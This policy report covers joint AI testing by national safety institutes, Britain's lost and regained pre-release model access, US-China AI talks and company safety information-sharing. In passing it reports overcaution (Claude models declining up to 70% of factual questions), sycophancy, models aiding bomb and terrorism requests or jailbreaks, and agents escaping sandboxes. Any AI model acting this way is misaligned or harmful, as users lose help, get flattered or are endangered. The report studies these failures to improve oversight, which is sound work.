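On the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples first, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Their scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together until they found the cause. They had set different limits on the length of the model's working, and their software picked the final answer out of the text in different ways. After they corrected this, the highest and lowest scores were 1.6 points apart.

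The gap on the reading test was larger, with the American score 9.4 points above the British one. It also had a different explanation. The three teams had deliberately written different instructions for the model. The Americans had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the others gave basic instructions and didn't ask for reasoning.

If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on the reading test, the American institute would have demanded them and the British and Singaporean institutes would not have. The same disagreement could arise over a cyberattack or virology test, where such a law is more plausible.

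Scores alone are therefore not very useful for governments to exchange. The institutes could explain the differences in their results because they also shared code, settings and transcripts. The exercise also complicates the argument that repeating tests is wasteful, since the mistake in the maths scores was found only because three teams had done the same work. Governments could save effort by building each test once, but at least two teams should probably run it.

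### Testing in ten languages

The network's next exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

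The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

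Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, though they stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In five languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway.

One government would struggle to test models in several languages alone. A literal translation can leave an English name or a foreign cultural reference in the prompt, which a native speaker is more likely to notice. The test results are only indicative, however, because most came from a single run per language and few people checked the grades.

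### Testing agents

In July 2025 the network turned to testing AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two sets of tests. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and Britain led the tests on cyberattacks.

The fraud and leak tests again used AI models as graders. One grader disagreed with the human checkers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the graders were more lenient than people, because they missed inconsistencies and subtle signs of harm. A government that relied on them alone would probably report that an agent was safer than it was, and another government couldn't detect the error from the final score.

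In the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on the same tasks and then varied the settings. When the testers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, one model did worse and the other hardly changed. Governments therefore can't make a comparison fair just by agreeing on one temperature for every model. The testers recommended finding the best settings for each model first.

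They also found faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. The models could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

Some lessons were soon out of date. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes, though the testers warned that this might not hold for more capable models. Nine months later, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's performance in AISI's simulated attack was still improving near a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit that had seemed sufficient.

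### Who could repeat the tests alone

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in the network's three published exercises. Most members ran a model in at least one exercise, but several of them only repeated or varied tests that another institute led. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, graded answers in the language exercise and designed fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but no document shows that it ran a model in either.

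Dividing the work this way is efficient, and Kenya's knowledge of Kiswahili was valuable. But Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test doesn't give an institute control over the test's design or the resources needed to run it. If the leading institutes stopped cooperating, a member that had only translated prompts might be unable to continue testing. It is unclear from the published records whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone.

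The United States helped lead the first exercise but isn't listed as a participant in the other two. The network has also had more practice sharing methods than sharing new models. Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises, so the institutes didn't need permission from a developer or another government to use them.

### How AISI lost access and regained it

In mid-June 2026, Britain's access to new American models still looked secure. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

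On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models.

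In a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, AISI said it had tested GPT-6 Astra. It also said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. AISI could still use the public versions, but could not test them without their safeguards.

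Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official explained that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

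If that had always been the policy, it had not previously stopped AISI from testing models before release. American agencies may have tested GPT-6 Astra before AISI did, which would have made the request less of a change than it appeared. But the public doesn't know which government saw that model first.

Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed the request on 25 September, while others played down its effect. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

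The reported reversal came 17 days after Politico reported the White House's request, but AISI may have been without some models for longer, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI 40 days before the reversal. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that model.

By mid-October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

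### Access that depends on goodwill

The memorandum and the network didn't prevent the American request because neither sets out when an ally may see a new model. The reversal was just as informal, and no published agreement stops the White House from making the same request again.

Still, the arrangement recovered quickly. OpenAI and Google kept supplying models, which suggests they find AISI's work useful, and the American government changed its mind within weeks without a public threat from Britain. A country with a less skilled institute might have waited longer.

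A written timetable could serve both governments better. If American agencies got a model 45 days before its public release and Britain's AISI got it 15 days later, the Americans would have time to start fixing their own systems, and AISI would have 30 days instead of the four it had with GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a guaranteed interval, an American review that lasted until the day of release would leave AISI no time. Developers, however, would have to finish the model earlier or release it later.

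Britain could also reduce its dependence on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI support British evaluation companies and research ways to verify claims about AI and trace what agents do. AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, is already popular with other national institutes. This work would keep AISI useful to other governments during another interruption, but British officials wouldn't learn from it what an unreleased American model could do to British networks.

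### Access for other governments

In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after it had launched the newer Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU has an advantage over Britain because its AI Office can legally demand access to a model sold in Europe, but that power would be hard to use on a model that Anthropic offers only to American organisations.

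Less is known about Japan, Australia, Canada and the network's other members. If Anthropic's statement to AISI was accurate, none of them had Mythos 5.1 in mid-September. It is unclear whether they have since tested any of the newest closed American models before release. Their institutes can still do useful work on public models, especially on safeguards in their own languages.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

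The United States and China share far less with each other than the network's members do, but they have agreed to talk. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September that the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold their next exchange by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

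China confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting the term "super intelligence". The ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), which would be hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to worldwide rules.

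US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices in November for testing advanced models before their release. It is unclear whether that exchange took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, says the two countries' incident channel was still being set up.

Exchanging best practices is much less risky than exchanging models. The United States could explain to China how to keep an agent inside a sandbox without revealing what its newest model can do. Both countries would benefit, since an agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country could attack a company in the other.

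The incident channel needs more preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consulting firm, said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, which would probably require technical staff. He thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

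Triolo's threshold would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if the victim were in China, while Chan's might not. A low threshold gives earlier warnings, but each government would have to admit more of its companies' failures to a rival. The United States may have begun to meet Triolo's first condition, since Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

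### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in January 2027, wants an agreement that includes both countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he aims to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to approve at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

Burnham had already said in September, during a visit to the United Nations, that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The G20 works by consensus and can't force its members to do anything, so Trump could keep binding rules out of the text or ignore them afterwards.

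On 4 December, four days after Burnham's committee appearance, King Charles hosted representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at Buckingham Palace, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together American and European leaders, published ten principles developed from an earlier meeting in Scotland. One is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design".

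The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. The published accounts mention no duty to give models to foreign testers or to share results, so companies can support the principles without changing how they work with AISI. The meeting suggests that Britain can bring the companies together, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept an agreement with firm commitments.

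A modest G20 agreement on testing methods and incident warnings may have a better chance than common regulation. The network's members have been working on common testing methods since 2024, and the United States and China have said they will discuss both testing methods and incident warnings. Such an agreement wouldn't need a global regulator, which Trump objects to most clearly. It also wouldn't give any country access to another's unreleased models, so Britain would still have to negotiate access with the United States.

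## Can rival companies test and warn one another?

Rival developers build similar models and protect them in similar ways, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. The companies also share suppliers. In July 2026, Anthropic's discovery of a contractor's mistake led to warnings for three other developers whose tests had the same fault.

Companies still have reasons to keep quiet. A detailed warning can reveal how a company's safeguard works, or embarrass the company if the warning leaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that companies share less when they fear a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty. Lawyers are particularly cautious about competition law, which restricts the agreements rivals can make with each other.

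### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already public. Each company relaxed some of its outer safety filters for the other, so the tests mostly measured how the models themselves behaved, not how well ChatGPT or the Claude app protected users.

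*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent built on Claude played the user and invented difficult situations in conversations of up to 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually without information identifying the model being tested.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including advice on bombs and terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

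OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models were very good at following a system's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's two models declined less often and made up facts more often.

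Each company published some results that favoured its rival, which makes both reports more credible than an ordinary product comparison. But neither company claimed to have produced a precise ranking. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. In one of its tests, OpenAI replayed conversations designed to trick its own models, so it could have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. OpenAI's automatic grader also made errors, and after allowing for them, the company judged Claude equal to o3 in one jailbreak test.

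The exercise is only modest evidence that rivals find problems a developer has missed. OpenAI said the problems Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, although it valued some unfamiliar scenarios, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. The results also came too late to affect any of the six releases, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results appeared.

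It is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. OpenAI wrote that shared testing tools would make future rounds easier. Anthropic expected such projects to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. It thought that publishing its tests would help more people. Publishing takes less work, but it loses the benefit of keeping the questions secret.

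### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

A joint exercise takes months to arrange, so companies also need a way to pass on urgent warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs a private channel for this. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what they may share:

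- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data;
- threats, such as an attempt to break into a model, and who may be behind it;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

Recipients can use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve a safeguard or design a test. If one member warns that its model has become good at breaking into industrial control systems, another can check its own model for the same ability but shouldn't use the warning to plan a competing product.

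The public knows little about how well the channel works. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the Forum said this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged or how many led to a fix.

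The most specific known use involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who distill their models without permission. This matters for security because a copy can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. The companies also have a commercial motive, as US officials have estimated that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Companies may be less eager to share a warning that protects only the public.

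The contractor, Irregular, warned Meta and Google about the summer's break-ins. Warnings may also have gone through the Forum's channel, but nobody has said so publicly. xAI isn't a member of the Forum, so it would have missed any that did. In February the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

Members have also lacked a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the one security specialists use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how broadly the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Such a scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 justified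 restricting the model.

The Forum wants to keep this kind of sharing separate from legal duties to report incidents. It argues that companies would share less if warning a rival about a near miss also obliged them to notify a regulator. That is probably true, but the separation could keep some of the most important events private. SB 53 probably doesn't cover most cases where a model escapes a test without causing harm, so a company could tell the five other members about one without telling any public body. The Forum could reduce this problem by publishing anonymous yearly totals of these incidents.

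### What competition law allows

American competition law treats a warning about a security flaw very differently from an agreement about what to sell. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce that law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covers technical details of attacks and defences, but not prices, costs, customers or business plans.

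The table applies that distinction to AI. The ratings are approximate, because the legality of any exchange depends on its details.

| What rivals exchange or agree | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, signs of an attack, defences | Low | Helps each company protect its own model without limiting competition |
| Incident reports and joint safety tests | Low if narrowly designed | Can improve safety, but may reveal future products |
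| Abilities of unreleased models, common technical standards | Higher | Can influence product design or shut out smaller rivals |
| Release dates, training budgets, prices | High | Makes it easier to stop competing |
| A joint limit on the pace of development | Highest | A court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output |

If a developer finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model, it can send the rival the prompt and explain how to block it. Proposing that both companies also hold back their next models until March would carry much more legal risk, even if both sincerely want more time for safety work. Either company could lawfully decide on its own to wait.

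The Forum's agreement comes close to the line where it lets members share information about dangerous capabilities, because a model's capabilities are also what a developer sells. This may be one reason the agreement restricts how recipients use the information. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked the government in June for clear guidance on what companies can share, and said such guidance would be especially valuable for distillation.

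Guidance covers only how federal officials intend to use their own powers, so a state or a private company could still sue, although a court might find the guidance persuasive. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing laws protecting joint research only partly cover an agreement to slow development.

### The request for an exemption

Dario Amodei raised this problem in his September essay on pacing AI development. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

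FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption from competition law. He thought they wanted to keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing law was sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

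OpenAI partly agreed with the critics. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

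Reports differ on what companies requested. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the department was considering updating the 2014 guidance but that no AI company had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. On 7 October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have done so after Woodward spoke, or approached a different agency.

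Much of the disagreement goes away when sharing jailbreaks and jointly slowing down are considered separately. Companies have shared jailbreaks since 2025 without an exemption, so the case for exempting that work is weak. The law might forbid a joint slowdown, however, and only Congress can create a new exemption; officials can't do it through guidance. But an exemption broad enough for a slowdown would also let the leading companies protect themselves from competition, so Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei's motives are good.

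A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption will survive in the final version.

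The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for a narrow exemption. It protects companies that exchange signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Congress has extended the Act only until 11 December 2026. The House version of the defence bill would extend it to 2035, but the Senate hadn't started debating its own version by early November. If the Act lapses, companies will lose some of their legal protection for sharing cyber warnings.

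Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body is modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules. Without a similar check, three large companies could write standards that suit themselves and are expensive for smaller rivals to meet. The Accord's signatories will also discuss standards at their regular meetings, so the same legal questions could arise there.

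### Early access for defenders

Developers can also warn defenders about a powerful model by letting them use it first. Meserole points to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which give trusted security specialists advanced cyber tools to find and fix flaws sooner. Both programmes also aim to help protect critical infrastructure. They resemble the "trusted partners" arrangement in the federal testing process, but the companies set them up themselves.

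AI systems had found real flaws well before these programmes began. In a 2024 government competition, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. By August 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent had reported 20 flaws in popular open-source software, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had found 15 previously unknown ones with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These cases show that defenders can benefit from the technology, but not how much early access helps them.

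Participants should report how many flaws software makers have confirmed and fixed, and how long users took to install the patches. The federal clearinghouse could collect some of these figures. A count of discovered flaws would be a poor measure of success. If defenders find 1,000 flaws and software makers patch only 100, the other 900 still endanger users, and a leaked list would help attackers.

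Meserole expects AI-assisted attacks to be especially serious for small water, energy and healthcare operators and local governments, which often have weak defences. Few of them have staff who could use a frontier model to search software for vulnerabilities, so a programme may protect them better by admitting the companies that make their software instead. Security firms that are not admitted may object that their competitors get an unfair advantage. Publishing the admission criteria would help to answer them.

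Early access also gives defenders only limited time. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, a small hospital that takes a year to install a patch may still be exposed when attackers can download a model able to find the flaw.
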